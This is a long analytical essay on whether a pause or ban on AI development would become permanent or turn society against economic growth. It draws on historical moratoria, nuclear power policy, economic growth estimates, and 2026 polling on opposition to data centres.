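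Barnett's range is still one person's judgement rather than a calculation from data, and its upper end is five times its lower end. Other people can check his historical examples.

### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Barnett sorts past moratoria into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that turned into indefinite bans.

| Restriction | How it began | What happened |
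|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research (joining DNA from different organisms) | Scientists' voluntary pause, 1974 | Research resumed under safety rules within two years |
| Genetic screening in the US | Partial halt by the Food and Drug Administration, 2013 | The agency lifted it |
| Gain-of-function research (altering microbes in ways that can make them more dangerous) | US funding pause, 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017, then ordered a new pause in 2025 |
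| Nuclear tests above ground | Moratorium among the nuclear powers, 1958 | Testing resumed in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned it |
| Human cloning | Bans and moratoria in many countries | Still in place |
| Germline editing (genetic changes that children inherit) | Bans and moratoria in many countries | Still in place |
| German nuclear power | Three-month moratorium, 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |

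The recombinant DNA pause ended quickly for reasons that may not apply to AI. Biologists had a fairly narrow worry about whether laboratories could contain the new organisms, and they agreed on precautions. They also badly wanted to get back to work. By contrast, there is little pressure to lift bans on human cloning because hardly anybody with power wants to clone a person. As with recombinant DNA, many people want to continue working on AI, but its safety is much harder to settle.

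Nuclear testing is a weaker example of a lasting pause than Barnett suggests. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming testing in 1961, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that the most powerful bomb in history exploded that year. The 1963 treaty was a new decision by governments that had seen the moratorium fail. They could accept it partly because it still let them test underground.

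Most laws against cloning and germline editing were passed without an end date. They are good evidence that societies can refuse a technology for decades, but they provide little evidence about whether a pause with an end date will continue past that date.

### Nuclear power

Germany is the best example of a short pause turning into a permanent policy. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every reactor. But Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd. Żałują decyzji sprzed 25 lat. "Nieodwracalna"* (2026) dates that plan to June 2001, when Gerhard Schröder's government agreed on a gradual exit with the plants' operators. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, and the moratorium suspended that extension. Because Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power, its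 case fits Barnett's fear that people with other aims will take over a pause better than it fits the idea that pauses lengthen by themselves.

Nuclear capacity in the United States has stayed roughly flat since 1990 without any ban. According to AI Impacts, the Atomic Energy Commission expected in 1973 that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames a regulatory ratchet, in which regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were too expensive to build. Barnett agrees that this is part of the explanation.

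Another explanation for nuclear power's stall is economic. In Harvard University's *Getting from No Nuclear to Slow Nuclear*, a researcher named Ford says the main barriers are the high price of new plants and competition from cheap gas and renewables. The two explanations overlap, since strict rules make plants more expensive. But if nuclear power stalled mostly because cheaper energy was available, its history is a poor guide to how regulation would affect AI, which may have no cheap substitute.

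Several countries have recently tried to undo their restrictions on nuclear power. Italian voters rejected it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011. On 23 September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for its return, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law gives the government a year to write rules for licensing reactors, but doesn't authorise any. In a June survey about 55 per cent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among younger people who don't remember Chernobyl. One survey can't establish why opinion changed, but it suggests that a restriction based on fear of a particular event may weaken as the people who lived through it die.

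Switzerland is moving faster, though the outcome is still open. Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017, and parliament voted to lift it in June 2026 (Dönmez, 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). Opponents then needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum (Infobae, 2026, *El Parlamento suizo aprueba el plan para permitir nuevas centrales nucleares*). They say they collected more than 131,800, and a vote is expected on 28 February 2027 at the earliest (Swissinfo, *Swiss referendum against new nuclear power stations submitted in Bern*).

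Even if Switzerland lifts its ban on new nuclear plants, utilities may not build any. Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again—But No One Wants To*, found that the big utilities weren't willing to commit to building one, and that a new plant is unlikely to start up before 2045, which is 27 years after the ban took effect. However, the utilities are reluctant as much because of money as because of the law.

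Germany hasn't reversed its decision to close its nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that former plant managers and other experts told the government in June that restarting them was technically feasible and sensible.

American regulators are changing course too. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, describes a "once-in-a-generation overhaul" of the rules but says the country has lost the ability to build reactors quickly or at scale. According to Breakthrough Journal, companies are building two small Kairos reactors in Tennessee and a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, along with about half a dozen demonstration reactors. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy warns that no reform is guaranteed to last, and that investors will stay away if each administration changes the rules.

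These cases are fairly encouraging evidence that entrenched restrictions can end. Parliaments have voted to undo bans after roughly eight years in Switzerland and nearly forty in Italy, without a revolution or collapse. A forty-year AI pause could still lead to a great many deaths if AI would have produced better medicine, even though the delay itself would hardly affect the far future.

AI differs from nuclear power in two ways that affect how a restriction would be reversed. First, reactors take many years to build, and an industry that stops building them loses the expertise. Developers can train an AI model in months and would have better chips after a pause than before it, so the likely problem when a pause ended would be moving too fast. Second, countries that restricted nuclear power could always see its benefits elsewhere. Italy gave up its own reactors but kept buying nuclear electricity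 from its neighbours. Under a worldwide ban on AI, no country would have carried on for others to observe.

### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

People may think restraint is hopeless because they overlook cases where it happened. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes many technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many need more analysis. He argues that such cases are easy to miss because weapons that nobody built get far less attention than those that exist. Historians who do notice an unbuilt weapon may assume that it would never have worked.

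This is a good reason to think restraint is more common than it looks, but a list of successes can't show how common it is without a count of the technologies people tried and failed to stop. Some of the listed cases are also doubtful. The essay attributes the decline of American electric cars in the early 1900s to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as likely an explanation. Other cases, such as the five thousand years weavers went without the flying shuttle, involved no restraint because nobody had thought of the technology yet.

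AI Impacts has its own collection of technologies that ordinary institutions held back for a long time. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), though no law forbids it. Regulators have almost eliminated human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty but secretly continued its programme, which shows the risk of relying on signatures. When such restrictions work, it is usually because people made a concerted effort, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that they happen by default.

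Neither collection settles whether temporary pauses become permanent, because most of the cases never had an end date. Barnett's list contains only five pauses that clearly began as temporary. The pauses on recombinant DNA, genetic screening and gain-of-function research ended. The German pause became permanent. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed, and a treaty later replaced it. So one or two of the five led to a lasting ban, but five hand-picked cases can't give a reliable rate.

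The features these cases share may be more useful. Verfassungsblog lists several that seem to have helped people hold back in the past, such as long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. AI mostly lacked these in 2022, and developers now sell products at every intermediate step. This makes a long pause harder to begin and probably easier to end. According to AI Impacts, one feature that favors restraint is that only a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain.

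### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

Barnett's strongest objection to an indefinite pause is that somebody would probably break the agreement unless something close to a world government enforced it. He compares AI with tax havens, which most governments would like to get rid of. A small country can gain so much by cutting taxes on capital that some country always does. A country that built advanced AI while the others held back could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

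Training also gets cheaper over time. Using a middle estimate of how much computing the human brain does, Barnett thinks developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. An international ban on making chips might raise their price by 1,000 per cent, but at the historical rate of improvement, the price would return to its original level within seven to ten years. Better algorithms lower the cost further. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months.

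Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train when the ban begins. If hardware prices halved every two and a half years, training it would cost about $60 million after ten years. If algorithms also kept improving as fast as they have in computer vision, it would cost about $6,000. Inspectors can watch the few organisations able to spend $60 million on training, but at $6,000 they would have to watch almost everybody. They would also have to stop researchers from sharing new ideas, and most countries treat such sharing as free speech. Barnett therefore thinks that keeping a ban for more than a few decades could plausibly require a global police state, though he is uncertain.

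Barnett borrows an earlier Bostrom paper's description of a surveillance state in which every citizen has to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that officers can check at any time. The harm might also outlast the pause. Barnett notes that, decades after reunification, East Germans are still much more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians.

AI Impacts disputes the assumption that algorithms would keep improving so fast, arguing that if advanced AI were illegal, money and talented people would go elsewhere and progress would slow dramatically. In the example, algorithmic improvement accounts for the difference between $60 million and $6,000, so much of the case for a police state depends on this assumption. AI Impacts also argues that innovation usually happens in a few places that are difficult to recreate, and that countries known for flouting international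 rules rarely attract it.

Another reply, from a commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, is that states would sooner give up the pause than accept a world dictatorship. The commenter also found it hard to imagine Western countries agreeing to total surveillance. Barnett answered that totalitarian government has been common, and that about 26 per cent of people already live in closed autocracies. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the commenter doubted a *global* dictatorship, and existing autocracies compete with other countries.

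In the discussion of her *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose estimated a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if a worldwide pause worked, and a 1 to 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from a failure of alignment. On these figures, a pause would be a very bad trade even if it removed all the risk from AI. Even someone who put that risk at 20 per cent, as Astral Codex Ten does, would have to reject such a pause if they accepted Belrose's figure for tyranny and thought permanent tyranny about as bad as extinction.

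Much depends on what it means for a pause to work. A critic asked Belrose whether she had in mind an international body with its own military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. She allowed for both but thought success would very likely require global government. The critic's best evidence against this was nuclear weapons, which states have mostly contained without a global government. About ten countries have them, far fewer than could build them. But making nuclear weapons requires large, visible facilities, and they can't be downloaded as AI models can.

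The enforcement argument implies that a permanent ban would be more frightening but also less likely. If a ban can last only under a police state, and most people won't accept one, the ban will end. According to AI Impacts, Barnett has argued that existing institutions might sustain a pause for 50 years but that 1,000 years would require something more dramatic. Most of the historical evidence covers only about 50 years. AI Impacts doubts that even a police state would last 1,000 years, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. A pause of several decades would meet Barnett's definition but fall far short of permanent stagnation. It would probably last much longer only if people continued to want it.

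### How a pause can misfire

Bostrom lists permanence as one of fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. A pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to support one later when it would help. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Research might move to less careful developers, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Countries that sign an agreement might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. If a campaign failed and no disaster followed, the people who gave the warning could be discredited, and a heated campaign could turn some supporters violent. Bostrom also suggests that a pause could cause a recession and make people gloomier about the future.

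One supporter of a pause replied that most of these arguments attack strawmen. Cheating and secret research could make a pause fail, the supporter argued, but that doesn't show that racing ahead is safer. A successful pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms, so it wouldn't set up a sudden jump in progress when it ended. The world economy grew well before advanced AI, so a pause needn't cause a recession. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without having created a world dictatorship.

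The reply is right that the problems with a failed pause are not an argument against a successful one. But people deciding whether to push for a pause can't know which kind they will get, so each possible failure still counts in proportion to its likelihood. The supporter's successful pause also closely resembles the one Barnett fears. It would cover hardware and algorithms, have no fixed length, and end only when there was global consensus that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. Global consensus is rare, and a few determined countries might be able to block it for decades.

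Supporters who want a pause to end could write the law to expire on a set date unless legislators voted to renew it, which would put the burden on those who wanted to continue. The law could also name the tests a system must pass and who would judge the results. Or it could exempt particular kinds of AI as experts came to understand them, as one participant in the 2023 debate proposed. None of these provisions would bind a later government, and Germany's moratorium had an end date, but a later government would at least have to extend the pause openly. Instead of a pause, Barnett prefers licensing and compulsory liability insurance for AI companies.

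How likely a pause is to end depends partly on who imposes it. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. At present, any lead amounts to a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of permanence, because development could not continue anywhere. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

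## Could restricting AI turn a society against growth in general?

A pause on AI could end on schedule and still leave people warier of new technology than before. In that case *w*, the share of the possible future that people choose to pursue, would be lower than when the pause began. This outcome depends on several steps, any of which could fail, though critics of restriction sometimes treat it as obvious.

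### From a rule about AI to a dislike of growth

A government has to justify restricting AI by some principle, for example that nobody may release a technology until its makers have shown it to be safe. People then apply the principle to other technologies, such as gene editing or fusion reactors. Agencies, campaign groups and protected industries form around the rules and gain reasons to defend them. Eventually the public comes to distrust growth and to see blocking new technology as normal.

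| Step | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| A broad principle justifies the restriction | Laws and speeches whose reasons apply to much more than AI |
| People apply the principle elsewhere | Later rules that copy the AI rule, and more of them in places that restricted AI than in similar places that didn't |
| Institutions and interest groups form | Budgets, jobs and lobbying that outlast the original danger |
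| Public attitudes follow | Surveys about growth in general, before and after, with a comparison group |

If the first step and each step after it had a 50 per cent chance of following from what came before, the whole chain would have about a 6 per cent chance. In the earlier example, where *p* was 0.80 and *w* was 0.60, a restriction that raised *p* to 0.85 was worthwhile unless *w* fell below about 0.565. With a 6 per cent chance of spillover, *w* would have to fall almost to zero when spillover happened to bring its average down to 0.565. But if the restriction raised *p* by only half a percentage point, a fall in *w* from 0.60 to 0.54 when spillover happened would cancel the benefit.

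These probabilities are made up, and the steps needn't happen in this order. If attitudes changed first and caused the institutions to change, multiplying the four probabilities would understate the danger.

### How broad is the principle?

A society could restrict AI on the principle that nobody should build something that might kill everyone and that nobody knows how to test. That principle covers advanced AI and perhaps some work on engineered pathogens, but not housing or vaccines. A principle that new technology needs public consent before it can disrupt people's lives would cover almost everything.

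Campaigners for a pause use both narrow and broad principles. Elmore and De Simone, who run PauseAI US, apply the narrow kind when they say that they are excited about new technology and that their opponents wrongly group AI with smartphones and the steam engine. They think nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, though still a poor one. But their conditions for resuming development are broader than solving alignment. They suggest that society might also need plans for mass job loss, broad consent through something like a global referendum, and a cultural shift towards deeper thought about the future.

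Electricity would have failed those tests in 1880, and so would most of the inventions that made people rich. A law based only on the safety argument would therefore set a much narrower precedent than one based on the whole list.

### When the exception is most of the economy

Supporters of a pause often say that they favour growth and are making an exception only for AI because it is unusually dangerous. Barnett replied in 2026 that this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. AI would then produce most new inventions and improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be much like stopping technology itself. Barnett compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, because electricity was a single technology that many later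 ones needed.

The comparison shows how large the loss could be, but not that attitudes would change. A country that gave up electricity in 1880 would still have had railways and steam engines, and its people might have gone on liking both. Similarly, if AI raised growth from 2 to 20 per cent a year and a government then stopped AI, growth would probably fall back towards 2 per cent, though it could fall further if AI had replaced human researchers.

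If AI restrictions affected the growth norm, it would probably be through how people justified the sacrifice to themselves. Voters who keep refusing something that would make them much richer need a reason. The danger of AI is a good reason at first, but it may feel less convincing after several decades without a disaster, and voters would then be tempted to decide that being richer isn't worth much anyway. Banning a technology that matters little to growth doesn't create this pressure, and hardly anyone thinks less of prosperity because human cloning is illegal.

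So it matters how much growth AI will provide. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer this from what companies spend. The five largest American builders of AI infrastructure invested $381 billion in 2025 and expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 for this investment to pay off. That alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. In their most extreme scenario, further jumps of the same size raise the total to 58 points, and AI makes up 39 per cent of the economy instead of 8.

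The method assumes the companies are investing sensibly. If they are overbuilding, as telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s, the estimates are too high. Wachter and Wachter contrast their results with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

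The economist Charles Jones also expects modest effects for a decade or two. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) sets out his argument that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so making it free would help but wouldn't make everything else abundant. Even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of all economic inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 per cent in one illustrative calculation, probably over decades. Computers have become roughly 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

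These estimates are easier to compare as shares of growth. The last column below assumes that everything other than AI adds 2 per cent a year and that Jones's 19 per cent is reached over twenty years. It also ignores the difference between productivity and output, so it is only a rough guide.

| Estimate | Added by AI | Period | AI's share of all growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7 points | 10 years | 3% |
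| Jones | 19 points | 20 years | 28% |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further jumps | 5 points | To 2030 | 38% |
| Wachter and Wachter, most extreme scenario | 58 points | To 2030 | 88% |

Barnett's claim that AI would drive nearly all growth fits only the last row. But the modest estimates weaken his argument less than they seem to, because electricity didn't raise America's long-run growth rate either. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed its extraordinary run of inventions to keep growing at 2 per cent. If so, a country that had paused electricity would have grown more slowly. A country that paused AI could also fall below 2 per cent, even if AI would never have raised growth above that rate.

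Some theorists expect much faster growth than any of these figures. They predict "explosive" growth of about 30 per cent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. In their models, AI workers produce output that pays for more AI workers, who then produce more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that this depends heavily on returns not diminishing, and that there must still be demand for the goods. It cites an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years. The essay still allows for a dramatic speed-up, especially through AI's role in science.

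Well before it transforms the economy, AI could become too important in some kinds of research to be treated as a minor exception. Mathematicians, for example, don't need clinical trials, planning permission or new power stations, the kinds of requirements that Jones expects to hold back growth elsewhere.

A commenter on Barnett's argument thought that growth would speed up even during a pause. If AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, the commenter expected companies to keep adapting it to robotics and other uses, raising growth comfortably above 5 per cent a year. The commenter also expected robots to replace at least 10 per cent of manual labour by 2030, even with a pause by 2027. Barnett was confident that this wouldn't happen, with or without a pause. He added that most pause proposals would limit the supply of chips to AI companies, and that developers also need those chips to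 train robots, partly because they generate training data in simulations. He conceded that robotics would slow down less than language models, because a lack of data limits robotics more than a lack of computing power does.

Which of them is right depends partly on the restriction. The freeze the nonprofits are suing for would let companies keep running their current models and find new uses for them, while a limit on chips would restrict both new and existing AI. If the commenter is right about a capability freeze, people living through one would keep getting richer, so they wouldn't need to convince themselves that they didn't want more wealth.

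### Where belief in progress comes from

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, has studied why some societies welcome new technology and others resist it. His *Technological Inertia in Economic History* describes two kinds of opponents: people whose assets a new technique threatens, and intellectuals who object to new technology on principle. They usually act outside the market, for instance through politics. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* quotes him calling technological progress a "temporary and vulnerable process".

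People who oppose a technology to protect their jobs have no reason to oppose technologies that don't threaten them, just as weavers who want to ban a loom have no reason to object to steamships. If translators and accountants kept a pause on AI going to protect their jobs, they could do a lot of economic damage without changing anyone's view of growth. People who object on principle are fewer and usually have less at stake, but their reasons apply more easily to the next technology.

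Mokyr also argues that Britain industrialised partly because of a "culture of growth". Thinkers such as Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton promoted the idea that understanding nature could improve human life, and Britain had many skilled craftsmen who could put it into practice. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this belief in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

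Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2024) describe their method in a working paper of the same title. The method counts how often each word appears in a book and ignores word order. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together into 60 topics, and the researchers weighted each topic by how closely it related to science, religion and political economy. They scored every book for belief in progress, using a list of progress-related words from dictionaries and thesauruses, and for industrial content, using words from the indexes of Victorian machinery handbooks.

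The languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Books that combined science with political economy used more of the language of progress during the Enlightenment, and industrial books did so from the eighteenth century onwards. In the working paper, books on pure science were largely neutral about progress. Belief in progress showed up most strongly in practical books, written for people who might build or invest in something.

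A satire on improvement may score as highly in a word count as a book praising it, and surviving books are a poor guide to what most people thought. The timing also can't show whether belief in progress caused industrial growth or followed from it. The dates aren't very firm either, since the 2024 version, based on 173,031 works, put the separation of science from religion in the seventeenth century.

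Still, the study is useful evidence that growth norms can change over a few generations and that they change along with practical work. If people learn to believe in progress mainly from industries that deliver it, then closing the industry that delivers the most could weaken the belief. The study is probably the best historical support for the spillover claim, but the support is indirect, because Almelhem and colleagues tracked a rising belief in progress and did not study how a restriction affects such a belief. *Western society is shifting away from a culture of progress*, an online thread prompted by the working paper, argues that the belief is now declining. If so, the decline started before governments restricted AI, and anyone measuring a restriction's effect would have to allow for it.

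### The data-centre moratoria

American opposition to the data centres that house AI companies' computers is a more recent test. If opposition to AI were turning into hostility to growth in general, one might expect the opponents to talk about AI itself and to start opposing other kinds of building too.

Opposition to data centres is widespread. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, which applies to data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. It can last up to a year and ends once the state has finished writing its environmental standards (Reuters, 2026, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*). Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, but most of the rules in force are municipal (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). On 3 November voters in ten states decided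 41 local measures and chose some form of restriction in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

American opposition to data centres grew quickly. *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026) reports that the share of Americans strongly opposed to them rose from 24 per cent in August 2025 to 61 per cent a year later, according to surveys by the energy news site Heatmap. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 10,548 adults in July and August, in which 54 per cent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 per cent over the same period, but only 24 per cent thought they were mostly bad for local jobs. People were much more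 worried about data centres' effects on the neighbourhood than about economic growth.

Opponents of data centres gave similar reasons when they could answer in their own words. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. According to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*, 14 per cent mentioned dislike or distrust of AI and 12 per cent mentioned lost jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by their attitude to data centres. Of the arguments against them, 43 per cent were about resources and 34 per cent were complaints about secretive or disputed planning. The labelling rules counted a worry about water or electricity as opposition, which probably inflates the 43 per cent figure.

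Stated reasons can mislead. A resident who fears AI may talk about water because a planning board has to listen to complaints about water. John Velis, a Massachusetts state senator who supports new limits, thinks that anxiety about AI explains much of the anger (NEPM's *Ballot question campaign with WMass roots aims to restrict data center development*, 2026). When the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) listed five possible influences, including AI development, nearly 80 per cent of opponents said that all five had affected their view. People often agree with a reason they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so the true importance of AI is probably between this figure and Gallup's 14 per cent.

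The same researchers asked people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. People may not act on a price they name in a survey, but someone who would accept $10,000 is objecting to a bad deal and hasn't rejected growth.

There is also little sign that the hostility has spread to other technologies. Gallup asked about nuclear plants in the same words and found 53 per cent opposed to having one nearby, against 71 per cent for a data centre. If anger about AI were turning people against large industrial projects generally, opposition to nuclear plants would probably rise too, yet it is below the high of 63 per cent recorded since Gallup began asking in 2001.

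Opposition to AI seems to draw on an older habit of opposing construction. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, which criticises moratoria from the left, says that their supporters rely on the familiar tools of local opposition and red tape. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that California voters rejected both a data centre and housing. Californians were voting down housing long before they had heard of AI data centres, so these results are little evidence that AI restrictions cause wider opposition to growth. They do suggest that the two kinds of opposition could strengthen each other, since campaigners who learn to stop one project can use the same skills on another.

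Some new restrictions on data centres are hard to undo. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 86 to 14 per cent for a ban that only another public vote can lift. The mayor said this would make the ban harder to reverse than a council decision, and organisers hoped to influence neighbouring towns (Los Angeles Times, *Monterey Park takes landmark vote on banning data centers*, 2026). A measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and it can also be reversed only by a public vote (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). This is good evidence that restrictions become entrenched, but so far the precedent applies only to other data centres.

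Many of the measures are fairly narrow. Several apply only to projects above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Jim Fleming, who chairs the Massachusetts campaign, says he isn't against data centres in principle and would drop his ballot question if the legislature passed similar protections. The prospect of jobs could still outweigh support for restrictions in Maine, where Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year*, 2026).

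The opposition has not stopped the industry either, though the November votes could change that. Computing capacity under construction in the United States grew by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, even as opinion turned sharply against it. An analyst in The Standard's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) expected developers to move blocked projects elsewhere.

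### The missing measurement

No study discussed here measures whether restricting one technology changed people's attitudes to growth in general, and the data-centre polls asked only about data centres. For the spillover claim to hold, restrictions would also have to create new hostility, but in most cases the hostility came first. Americans already have a poor opinion of AI without a national pause. A Fox News poll cited in *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* found that 60 per cent of voters under 30 viewed AI unfavourably.

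The November ballots will be of limited help because 40 of the 41 measures went the same way. That leaves researchers almost no chance to compare towns that narrowly passed a restriction with similar towns that narrowly rejected one, by asking residents of both about housing, factories and new technology. They could still compare towns that voted with towns that never did, but the towns that hold such votes were probably more hostile to begin with.

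AI restrictions are recent, and a growth norm might take a generation to shift, so the lack of evidence for spillover doesn't show that it is rare. But anyone who gives spillover a high probability is relying on an argument about how people think, supported by a few historical comparisons.

### Precedents that point the other way

A serious AI disaster might turn people against technology more than a restriction that prevented it would. Suppose a restriction lowered the chance of a large but survivable disaster by 10 percentage points, and such a disaster would lower *w* by 0.2. The restriction would then prevent an average loss of 0.02 in *w*. If it also had a 6 per cent chance of causing a spillover that lowered *w* by the same 0.2, the average loss from the spillover would be only 0.012. On these invented numbers, someone who cared only about keeping society friendly to growth should support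 the restriction.

The historical evidence for this is limited too. Chernobyl turned Italians against nuclear power, but it didn't turn them against cars or computers. Perhaps a disaster usually discredits only one technology, just as a ban usually restricts only one. A disaster caused by AI could have wider effects if AI were by then involved in most new technology. In that case, Barnett's growth-share argument would support caution.

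Regulators sometimes protect trust in a technology by stopping it for a while. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for about twenty months after two crashes killed 346 people, and passengers didn't turn against aviation. Elmore and De Simone cite the same model, one of which later lost a door in midair, to argue that people want progress in aeroplanes to mean safety before anything else.

Some supporters of a pause also want it to set a precedent. They argue that governments that pause once will have the inspectors and agreements they need to do it again, perhaps at a later stage when a pause would be more useful. Critics of restriction would mostly agree that one pause makes more pauses likely, but they fear that the later ones would be unwise.

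The prediction could be wrong. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could put people off a later pause, and one critic of an immediate pause thought that stopping shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. A disappointing pause might therefore leave *w* unchanged, or even make people impatient with caution. Either way, it might make a later catastrophe harder to prevent.

Elmore and De Simone go further and say that pausing AI is itself progress. In their view, a pause would be full of research and learning, and would give people time to decide what future they want. Society already counts some refusals of technology as improvements. Governments banned the pesticide DDT with wide public support, as Research Money notes, because it persisted in the environment and thinned birds' eggshells. Farmers kept using other pesticides, and few people would call the ban a retreat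 from modern life.

A society could describe any refusal as caution and reflection on its values. People who had lost interest in growth might say this too, and they might believe it. One way to tell the difference is to see whether work resumes when the original reason for stopping goes away. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 went back to work once they had agreed on precautions. If an AI system met every safety condition that a government had set and the government then looked for new ones, the critics' worry about growth norms would be much harder to dismiss.

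## Would a norm set now last long enough to matter?

Even if an AI restriction made people more hostile to growth, that hostility might disappear within a few generations, long before anyone could settle another star. It would then make no predictable difference to the far future. Philosophers call this fading "washing out". Critics who say that a rule made today could shrink civilisation a million years from now need a reason to think the hostility would last, and supporters of restriction who appeal to the far future need a similar reason to think the benefits they hope for would last.

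### The 2024 argument about washing out

In the February 2024 exchange with Greenblatt about speeding up AI, Barnett also argued that supporting larger populations now makes them somewhat more likely in the very long run. This argument had little to do with arriving early. Total utilitarians generally prefer a very large population with low incomes to a small one with high incomes. Barnett counts AIs as part of the population, so he saw faster AI development as one way to support a larger one. He also argued that if civilisation ever fixed its values for good, earlier advocacy for population growth would make those values more likely to favour it. The worry about AI restrictions uses the same reasoning in reverse. If restrictions weaken support for growth now, that support is less likely to be among the values that last.

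A commenter posting as Pablo thought that speeding up AI was worth very little compared with, for example, making sure that AIs are sentient or that their lives go well, because how a transformative technology arrives matters far more than when. Barnett replied that this compared the short-term effect of his proposal with the long-term effect of Pablo's, although both proposals had short-term and long-term effects. Safety research may make AIs kinder to people in the near future, and might make the AIs of the distant future share human values. Faster development brings useful technology sooner, and might make distant populations larger. Barnett thought both long-term effects were very speculative. He preferred to do what looked better in the short term while keeping the long term in mind, and on that basis he didn't think safety research was clearly better than faster development.

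Pablo agreed that it is reasonable to assume by default that long-term effects wash out, but he suggested that the first generation to build human-level AI seems to have much more influence than the millionth over how much artificial sentience exists a trillion years from now. Greenblatt also expected the indirect effects to dominate. He thought keeping humans in control as advanced AI arrives would obviously make a massive difference, though people could debate whether it would be a good one. He leaned towards delay but didn't argue for it at length, and he accepted Barnett's complaint that nobody in the thread had compared the long-term effects in detail.

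### Does the demand for symmetry succeed?

Barnett is right that both sides have to pass the same test, but they may get different results because some changes are much harder to undo than others. A later parliament can repeal a law, for example, whereas extinction is permanent. Barnett accepts this for extinction caused by an asteroid. He thinks AI is different because AIs that replaced humans would still be around and might settle the galaxy themselves. If so, safety research would affect the values of whoever is in charge, and those values could drift over time.

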